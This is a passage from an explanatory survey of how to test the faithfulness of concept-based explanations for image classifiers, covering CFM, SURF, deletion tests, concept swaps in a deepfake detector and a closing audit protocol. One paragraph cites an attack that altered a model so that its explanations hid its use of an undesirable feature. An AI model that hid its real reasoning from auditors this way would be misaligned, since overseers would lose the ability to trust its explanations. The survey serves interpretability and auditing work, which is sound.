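FaCT's concepts have no names. The Language-aligned Concept Foundation Model (*CFM*; Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) learns concepts in CLIP's feature space, where text has vectors too. It splits the image into patches and uses DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, to smooth CLIP's features across similar patches. A sparse autoencoder then represents each patch with about 12 of 8,192 concepts. Each concept is named after the word or phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to its own.

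The autoencoder learns general concepts first, and the later ones represent what the general ones leave out, so a later concept's vector can be misleading on its own. For example, one that responded to baked potatoes was named "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. CFM corrects this by adding the vectors of more general concepts that are nearly always active in the same patches, in this case "potatoes".

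For classification, CFM pools the concept activations over the patches and trains a linear classifier on the result. The table compares it with SEG-MIL-CBM and with a linear classifier on CLIP's features, all using the same size of CLIP network:

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | 80.2% | 55.1% |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 78.5% | 51.2% |
| CFM | 78.9% | 55.4% |

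CFM was 1.3 points less accurate than the linear classifier on ImageNet and 0.3 points more accurate on Places365, so using named concepts lowered accuracy little, if at all, on these tasks. The Places365 gain depends on giving the classifier both the maximum and the average activation of each concept. With the maximum alone, accuracy was 0.4 points lower, which would put it just below the linear classifier.

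The results for location are more mixed. On PartImageNet, which outlines object parts, the average overlap (IoU) between a part and its best-matching concept was 44.3% when the best of 8,192 concepts was chosen separately for each image. The overlap fell to 15.3% when one concept had to represent the same part in all images. Wittenmayer and colleagues report that CFM beat the earlier methods they tested on both measures. CFM also had a C²-score of 0.465, but comparisons on this score may favour it because DINO shaped its features and a closely related model does the scoring.

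To test the names, the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5-mini whether the ten strongest concepts in each photograph were present. CFM's names were correct 42.8 percentage points more often than names drawn at random from its own list. The margins for two earlier methods were 26.2 and 20.4 points. This is good evidence that the names usually fit something in the picture, but it doesn't show that the concepts responded to those things or contributed to a label. The researchers say naming still needs improvement, especially for fine-grained concepts.

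### New classifiers and classifiers already in use

Replacing the classifier makes sense before deployment, when a team can still choose between models. The team can measure the loss of accuracy on its own images, check the concept names, and decide whether exact contributions are worth that loss. With SEG-MIL-CBM, it would also have to maintain CLIP, GroundingDINO and SAM and run them on every new image. If the only aim is to resist misleading backgrounds, the Waterbirds results suggest that a method such as GroupDRO is the better choice.

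Replacing a classifier already in use does not work for auditing it, because the auditor has to explain past decisions using the network that made them. A new model with similar accuracy may decide differently. If the old classifier is right on 80% of images and the new one on 79%, they could give different labels on as many as 41% of images. Even when both label an image "dog", one might have used the dog's fur and the other the lawn. The auditor can still recommend the new model for future decisions.

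## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An auditor explaining the network that made a decision needs a way to check the explanation against that network. The least demanding check requires only a ranking of the concepts and the classifier's output. Others require the weights of the final layer, access to the activations, or a program that can redraw the photograph.

### What deletion changes besides the concept

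Researchers usually start with the insertion and deletion tests. For external segments, they cover and uncover regions of the photograph. For internal concepts, they can instead change a concept's strength and let the rest of the network finish the calculation. Kumar and Ahuja list how earlier papers removed concepts, and the procedures differ widely:

| Method | What the test alters | How it removes a concept |
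|---|---|---|
| ACE | Pixels | Fills the region with grey |
| MCD | Pixels | Inpainting, which fills the region with invented content |
| HU-MCD | Pixels | Layer masking |
| CRAFT | Concept strengths | Sets the strength to zero |
| CDISCO | Pixels or network weights | Fills the region with grey, or sets the weights to zero |

(CDISCO finds concept vectors by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA.)

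Any of these can give the network an input unlike anything in its training data. Grey fill leaves a flat, dog-shaped patch on the lawn. If the probability of "golden retriever" then falls from 0.90 to 0.20, the test can't show how much of the fall, if any, comes from the patch rather than from losing the dog. Inpainting looks more natural, but it usually fills the gap with more of the surroundings, in this case grass. If grass raises the probability of "golden retriever", the fall understates what the dog contributed.

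Zeroing activations has a similar problem that is harder to see. Suppose the strengths of "head" and "muzzle" rise and fall together in every photograph. Setting "head" to zero while leaving "muzzle" at full strength produces a combination that no photograph would. If several layers follow, their response to this combination may have little to do with heads.

This objection is much weaker at the final layer, because the network's head is a weighted sum and removing a concept just subtracts its contribution. But it is still unclear which strength means "absent". If fur has a strength of 2 in this photograph and 1.5 in an average one, and each unit adds 4 to the logit, then setting fur to zero lowers the logit by 8, while setting it to the average lowers it by 2.

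Kumar and Ahuja conclude that deletion tests are unreliable and leave them out of their own comparison. They also cite an attack on explanation methods in which researchers changed how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. After the change, the explanation no longer showed that the model depended on an undesirable feature, but the model still used that feature on real data.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes some attempts to fix the test. ROAR retrains the model after removing the important content, so that the holes are no longer unfamiliar to it. This doesn't help an auditor, who would then be testing a different network. The ROAD paper showed that the outline of a hole can itself reveal the class, and its method fills in the holes instead of retraining the model.

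A smaller change may also stay closer to the activations the classifier normally produces. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) explains predictions with phrases. The researchers move the activations step by step along a phrase's direction, then in the opposite direction, and record the classifier's confidence in the label. With some competing methods, moving towards the phrase lowered the confidence, so the phrase given as a reason for the label was evidence against it.

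### Explanations with different units

The tests can't fairly compare explanations that remove different units, even with a perfect way of hiding them. Suppose the dog covers 40% of the photograph, the grass 55% and the ball 5%. One explanation treats the dog as a single segment. Another splits it into a head (10% of the photograph) and a body (30%), and hiding the head alone lowers the probability to 0.45. Both explanations rank the dog or its parts first, then the grass, then the ball.

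| | Whole dog | Head and body |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after each removal | 0.90, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.45, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Deletion area, by number of concepts removed | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Deletion area, by share of the picture hidden | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Lower scores are better, so the whole dog does better on one scale and the split dog does better on the other, even though the classifier and the order of hiding are the same. Internal concepts are even harder to put on a common scale, because a direction in activation space doesn't cover a fixed share of the picture.

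The tests also use only the order of the concepts. Contributions of 8, 0.3 and 0.2 get the same score as 3, 2.9 and 2.6, although a reader would draw very different conclusions from them. A good score for segments therefore supports only the claim that covering the highly ranked regions in this particular way changes the output more than covering the others. For internal concepts, it supports only the claim that changing the strength of the highly ranked concepts in this way changes the output more than changing the strength of the others.

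### SURF: checking whether the numbers add up

Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), the measure that Kumar and Ahuja propose, leaves the photograph and its activations alone. It checks whether the numbers in an explanation add up to the classifier's output. An explanation of label k gives concept j a strength s_kj in the image and an importance α_kj. SURF multiplies them and adds up the results:

ẑ_k = Σ_j α_kj s_kj + b_k,

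where b_k is the classifier's own constant. The final layer already has this form. Its one "concept" for each label is the direction of the label's weight vector, and the importance is the length of that vector. SURF has no parameters to train.

Kumar and Ahuja give three reasons for this design. A surrogate stands in for the reasoning a person would do to get from the explanation to the prediction, so a complicated one hides the step that needs explaining. The test should also use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, and count errors on all labels, because an explanation can get the winning label right and the rest wrong.

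They argue that earlier surrogates fail on all three counts. The surrogate used to evaluate ICE rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the network's head, without using the importance scores. ConceptSHAP's surrogate trains a small network, with about a million learned numbers, to do the rebuilding. With one concept per label, SURF needs about 200 arithmetic operations per image, compared with 614,000 for ICE's surrogate and 205 million for ConceptSHAP's.

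SURF reports two errors, each averaged over the test images. With C labels, they are

logit error = (1/C) Σ_k | z_k − ẑ_k |,

probability error = ½ Σ_k | p_k − p̂_k |,

where p and p̂ are the probabilities that the softmax gives for the true and the surrogate logits. The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between labels to correct the surrogate, so it lies between 0 and 1.

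Suppose the classifier has only two labels:

| | Golden retriever | Labrador |
|---|---|---|
| True logit | 3 | 1 |
| Surrogate logit | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| True probability | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Surrogate probability | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Difference | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The logit error is (0.5 + 1.0)/2 = 0.75 and the probability error is about 0.26. Both sets of logits rank "golden retriever" first, so this explanation would get a perfect score on a test that compared only the top labels. But the explanation puts "golden retriever" ahead by a fairly small margin, while the classifier gave it quite a high probability.

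The logit error and the probability error each detect mistakes that the other misses. Surrogate logits of 13 and 11 would give a logit error of 10 but a probability error of zero, because adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Conversely, a large mistake on the winning label barely raises a logit error averaged over a hundred labels. In one of Kumar and Ahuja's tests, on an older network called VGG11, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest logit error of any method, 0.47. But its probability error was 0.567, and it picked the classifier's top label on only 62.4% of images.

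### Random explanations should score worse

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real network, which makes it hard to test a measure of faithfulness. Kumar and Ahuja get around this by constructing explanations whose order of quality they know in advance. They used a ResNet-50 that they had further trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of about a hundred kinds of object. The perfect explanation copies the final layer. A worse one keeps the layer's directions but draws each importance at random between 0 and 1. The worst draws the directions at random too. These are the probability errors, averaged over ten runs:

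| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the final layer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and directions | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF gets the order right. ICE's surrogate can't detect the random importances because it never uses them. ConceptSHAP's surrogate has the weakness described earlier and rates random concepts far above the perfect explanation. (When the researchers trained it with a different objective, it scored 0.883 in all three cases.)

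The increase from 0.862 to 0.883 is small, but there was little room for a larger one. Importances between 0 and 1 probably shrink the logits enough to make all the labels almost equally likely. The surrogate with random importances still picked the classifier's top label on 97.5% of images, which is a good reason not to rely on top-label agreement.

### Results for seven methods

Kumar and Ahuja then scored seven methods on the same network, with five concepts per label. The last row adds the fully random explanation from their earlier check, which had one concept per label.

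| Method | Probability error | Logit error | Same top label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 1.04 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 1.97 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 2.60 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 3.33 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 3.19 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 3.28 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 3.17 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful to the network. They set no threshold for faithfulness, but even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong labels. ICE and the three methods below it have slightly larger logit errors than the random explanation.

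The ranking is less certain than the overall conclusion. On another network, InceptionV3, the sparse autoencoder again came first, with a probability error of 0.226 compared with 0.327 for MCD. It also came first on VGG11, but there ICE (0.616) beat MCD (0.738). In predicting facial attributes, MCD had the lowest logit error, 2.83 compared with 3.16 for the sparse autoencoder.

CRAFT's probability error is almost the same as that of the random explanation, yet it agrees with the classifier's top label on 90.6% of images. This could be because SURF treats CRAFT's Sobol indices, which lie between 0 and 1, as weights on the logit and multiplies them by concept strengths. If this turned the true logits (3, 1) into (0.6, 0.2), the top label would stay the same but the probability error would be 0.28. Multiplying both new logits by five would remove the error.

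By contrast, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances for MCD and HU-MCD from the classifier's own weights. For ICE they used TCAV, and if they used TCAV's usual score, every importance at the final layer is either 0 or 1. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the importance scores rather than from the concepts. Users see these scores, so a published explanation fails if its scores don't lead to the output, but that failure doesn't show that CRAFT found the wrong concepts.

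Another reason for the poor results, according to Kumar and Ahuja, is that most of the methods learn the concepts for a label only from images that the classifier gave that label. When SURF computes the "chair" logit for a photograph of an elephant, it uses the "chair" concepts, which fit the photograph badly. Someone who only wants to know why the classifier predicted "elephant" would never see that part of the explanation, but explaining why it predicted "golden retriever" and not "Labrador" requires both logits to be right.

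Which method looks better can also depend on the test. In the concept deletion test that Bhusal and colleagues ran on ImageNet, CRAFT was well ahead of ICE, but ICE did better than CRAFT on SURF's probability error. The two studies used different networks, images and numbers of concepts, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but neither ranking is safe to quote without naming the test that produced it.

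### Why HU-MCD's lead over MCD disappears

HU-MCD did better than MCD with five concepts per label, but MCD overtook it when Kumar and Ahuja increased the number. Both methods improved steadily with more concepts and then levelled off. This result qualifies the claim by Grobrügge and colleagues, who found HU-MCD more faithful in a deletion test.

MCD and HU-MCD both split the logit exactly if the explanation includes the remainder. SURF sets the remainder to zero because users can't interpret it, so the error for these two methods comes from whatever the named concepts leave out. HU-MCD's concepts come from single segments that the network processed in isolation, and a few of these, such as a dog's head or coat, may capture much of the evidence for the label. MCD's first few concepts come from whole images and may include more of the background. With more concepts, MCD can also cover directions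 that appear only when the network processes the whole scene, which isolated segments may never produce. This account fits the results, but Kumar and Ahuja did not test it.

Adding concepts helped the other methods less. CRAFT, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO improved only slightly or got worse on at least one of the errors, and the sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Asking for more concepts therefore may not fix an incomplete CRAFT explanation.

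### Where SURF does not apply

SURF applies only to the final linear layer, because the output is not a weighted sum of the activations at earlier layers. It therefore can't score CRAFT's sub-concepts or an explanation based on an early layer. Kumar and Ahuja stress that it also doesn't measure understandability. It doesn't check whether the concepts' names are right either.

The benchmark also leaves out methods such as EAC that use only segments. A more useful test of EAC is how well its Shapley values predict the classifier's output for masked copies of the photograph. Adding up the values for the intact photograph would not test faithfulness, because Shapley values always add up to the full output. In the earlier example, the values were 0.625 for the dog, 0.075 for the ball and 0.15 for the grass, and the empty picture scored 0.05. They predict 0.675 for the dog alone, where the classifier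 gives 0.60, and 0.275 for the ball and grass, where it gives 0.20. The average error over all eight combinations is about 0.04. The tester has to use the real classifier, not EAC's surrogate. The test also has the problems of grey fill.

### Swapping concepts between two images

An explanation that adds up may still not show how the classifier would respond if a concept changed. Testing that requires changing the concept and observing what the classifier does. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this inside a deepfake detector, which labels pictures of faces "real" or "fake". They extracted 16 concepts from its activations, then looked at examples to give them names such as "real-nose" and "fake-mouth".

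Their method splits the activations *a* of an image into a neutral base and an amount u_j of each concept:

a = a_base + Σ_j u_j e_j,

where e_j is the direction in which the network represents concept j. In the base, every concept sits exactly at the threshold between present and absent. The test keeps the base of one image, the source, and gives it the concept amounts of another, the target. If the concepts drive the prediction, the detector should now give the label it gave the target.

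Suppose "real-nose" is the direction (1, 0, 0), "fake-mouth" is (0, 1, 0), and the detector labels an image "fake" when the second activation exceeds the first. The source has a base of (1, 1, 2) and concept amounts of 3 and −1, so its activations are (4, 0, 2) and its label is "real". Replacing those amounts with the target's, −1 and 2, gives (0, 3, 2), and the label changes to "fake". The third activation keeps the source's value because it isn't part of either concept. If the detector had relied mainly on that activation, the swap would not have changed the label, and the researchers would have learned that their concepts had missed something.

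The detector gave the swapped images the target's label in 87.34% of cases. However, about 78% of the test images are fake. If the pairs were drawn at random from that set, and the detector labelled images fake and real in roughly the same proportions, the labels would agree about 66% of the time even if the swap did nothing. Vanian and colleagues report no such baseline and no swap with random directions. They also used this test to help choose the number of concepts, which may have raised the score.

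In a further test, the researchers tried to correct the detector's mistakes by adding or removing concepts, and succeeded on 99.8% of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because with only two labels, any direction that raises the correct logit will correct a mistake if one moves far enough along it. The result shows that the concepts can control the output, but the original mistakes could still have had another cause. The researchers limited the size of the changes by using high and low values that each concept takes in real data, but the resulting combinations may still be unlike those in the network's training data.

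The paper gives a single swap-test figure for all the fakes in the dataset, which could hide differences between the four methods used to make them. "Fake-nose" was present in 91.4% of the test images made with a method called DeepFakes, but in only 3.1% of those made with NeuralTextures and 1.1% of real images. The other "fake" concepts that drove the prediction were also about as rare in the NeuralTextures images as in real ones. If the detector catches these fakes, it must use the strength of the concepts or something that the 16 concepts don't cover. A swap test for each type of fake would help to settle this.

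One concept was present in 0.0% of the images but had a sensitivity score of 0.98 for "real", among the highest. The detector would respond to this concept if it appeared, but the concept can't explain any of the detector's actual decisions.

### Changing the concept in the picture

A test that intervenes inside a network can pass even when the explanation misnames a concept. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* points out that such an intervention shares parameters with the explanation. Suppose a vector named "grass" really represents a leash. Moving the activations along it changes the logit as the explanation predicted, so the test passes despite the wrong name. Redrawing the photograph without grass reveals the error if the logit stays the same.

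Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, set out how to do this for external concepts. Their framework combines the classifier with a causal model, which specifies how the concepts affect one another, and a generator, which turns a list of concepts into an image. They change one concept, let the causal model update the others, generate the new image and classify it. The resulting score is the probability of sufficiency:

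PS = P( ŷ would be 1 if the concept were set to 1 | ŷ = 0 and the concept is 0 ),

where ŷ is 1 if the classifier gives the label in question. If adding a ball to 100 photographs without one, none of them labelled "golden retriever", would change 12 of the labels to "golden retriever", the probability of sufficiency is 0.12.

This method avoids grey holes and impossible activations if the generator is good, but it requires more assumptions. If snow makes a picture brighter in the causal model, then adding snow also changes the brightness, and the score covers both effects. The same classifier could get a different score with another causal model. The generator might also change the dog's coat slightly while adding the ball. Bjøru and colleagues accept that the explanation depends on such assumptions and argue that people must interpret it under the same ones that produced it.

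### Auditing the source of the concepts

External concepts can also fail before the classifier is involved, if the outside model reports a concept for the wrong reasons. *ConceptSMILE*, a preprint from July 2026, tests for this with photographs of the retina. It audits MedSAM, a medical version of SAM, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Both report on three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The audit follows LIME's procedure, with about seven superpixels and 50 masked copies per photograph, but makes two changes. It records how far the model's response for each concept shifts, rather than a label's probability, and it uses decision trees as the surrogate instead of a linear model.

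Faithfulness here is the correlation, across copies of an image with different parts hidden, between how much of a concept's region is hidden and how much the response for that concept changes. The response for "vessels" should change when vessels are hidden but not when something else is.

The researchers used 40 photographs, ten from each of four datasets. The vision-language model's correlations for vessels ranged from 0.58 to 0.71 across the four datasets. Its correlations for lesions and the optic disc were much lower, and none was statistically significant. MedSAM's correlations for lesions ranged from 0.41 to 0.62, but its correlation for vessels fell to 0.13 on one dataset. Only three of MedSAM's twelve correlations were significant, which is unsurprising with ten photographs per dataset.

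The surrogate accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's responses, compared with 51% for the vision-language model. This measures how predictable the responses are, not whether they depend on the right region. The paper's comparison of how well the two models locate concepts is best ignored, because some of the vision-language model's scores are probably copying errors. Many of them match figures for the surrogate's fit elsewhere in the paper to four decimal places.

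In another test, the researchers added a date or a hospital logo to the photographs and measured how much of the explanation stayed the same, on a scale from 0 to 1. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc scored at least 0.96 with the date. Its explanations for blood vessels scored between 0.25 and 0.43 with the logo, although the logo is unrelated to the vessels. This test is easy to understand and takes few resources, and anyone who plans to use a segmentation model for explanations could run it on their own images.

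The audit divided each image into only seven superpixels, so a small lesion shares its patch with vessels and healthy tissue. Black patches also look as unnatural in a retinal image as in an ordinary photograph. A more important limit is that the audit included no diagnostic classifier. A good result therefore shows that the external model uses the right part of the image to detect lesions, but not that any diagnosis depended on them. The researchers also tried to include Google's Gemini, but repeated queries with altered images appeared to trigger the provider's restrictions. Auditors who can reach a model only through a company's server may run into the same problem.

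### A short protocol

Each of these tests can miss a bad explanation, but four checks together catch many of the failures. The checks work for both external and internal concepts, with small changes.

1. Replace the concepts with random ones and repeat the whole evaluation. For internal concepts, draw random directions and importances. For segments, hide random regions with the same total area. Repeat this many times, because an explanation that beats only 80 of 100 random versions has shown little. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter control. It compares the top concepts with an equal number drawn at random from those that also contributed positively. This is harder to beat than a draw from the whole vocabulary, most of which is usually irrelevant to any one photograph.

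2. Plant a cue and measure its effect. For example, add a small blue square to half of the golden retriever photographs, train a copy of the classifier on them, and paste the square into new photographs. If it raises the logit by 2 on average, an internal method should find a concept that marks the square and contributes about 2. An external vocabulary without a blue square should leave those 2 points in the remainder instead of giving them to "grass". The tester has to measure the effect, because the network may not have learned the cue. The check shows whether the method can find this kind of cue, but the original classifier may use others.

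3. Change the source of the concepts and keep the classifier. Replace SAM with another segmentation model, use a different set of labelled images, or restart an internal method from different random values. The classifier hasn't changed, so a large change in the explanation must come from the source or the method. Some errors in the source are harmless. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proves that wrong labels from an outside model need not spoil a concept, as long as the errors are unrelated to the features the network has learned. If the outside model misses grass at random, the grass vector can still be right. If it reports grass whenever it sees a dog, the vector will partly represent dogs. Two sources that share this habit would agree with each other and both be wrong.

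4. Report the unexplained remainder, for the runner-up as well as for the winning label. The dog photograph had a logit of 8.5 for "golden retriever" and 5.8 for "Labrador". Suppose the named concepts contribute 6.0 and 5.0. They account for 71% of the winning logit, which sounds reassuring, but for only 1.0 of the 2.7 points by which "golden retriever" won. The other 1.7 points come from something the explanation doesn't name. For segments, where the values add up by construction, report the average error on masked copies instead.
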